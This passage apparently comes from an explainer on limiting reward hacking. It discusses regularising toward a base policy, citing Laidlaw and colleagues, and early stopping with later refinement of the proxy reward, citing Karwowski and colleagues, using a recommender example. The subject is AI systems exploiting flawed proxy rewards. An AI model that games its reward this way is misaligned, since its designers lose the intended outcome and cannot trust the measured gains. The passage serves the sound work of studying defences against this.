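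The designer also needs a trustworthy base policy. For a language model, this is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and for traffic it can be a model of human drivers. A new kind of task may have no such policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is already close to the best one, their bound also limits how far the trained robot can fall short of the best, but then there is little left to gain. A poor base policy leaves more room for improvement, but the best improvements may require behaviour it never shows, which the guarantees do not cover.

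A designer who stops early may later recover some of the lost gain. Karwowski and colleagues suggest gathering more information about the true reward at the stopping point and then continuing with a better proxy. In the recommender example, a designer who assumes an angle of 60 degrees stops the robot at a utility of 19.3. If further evidence shows that the angle is at most 45 degrees, the robot can safely continue to 20.
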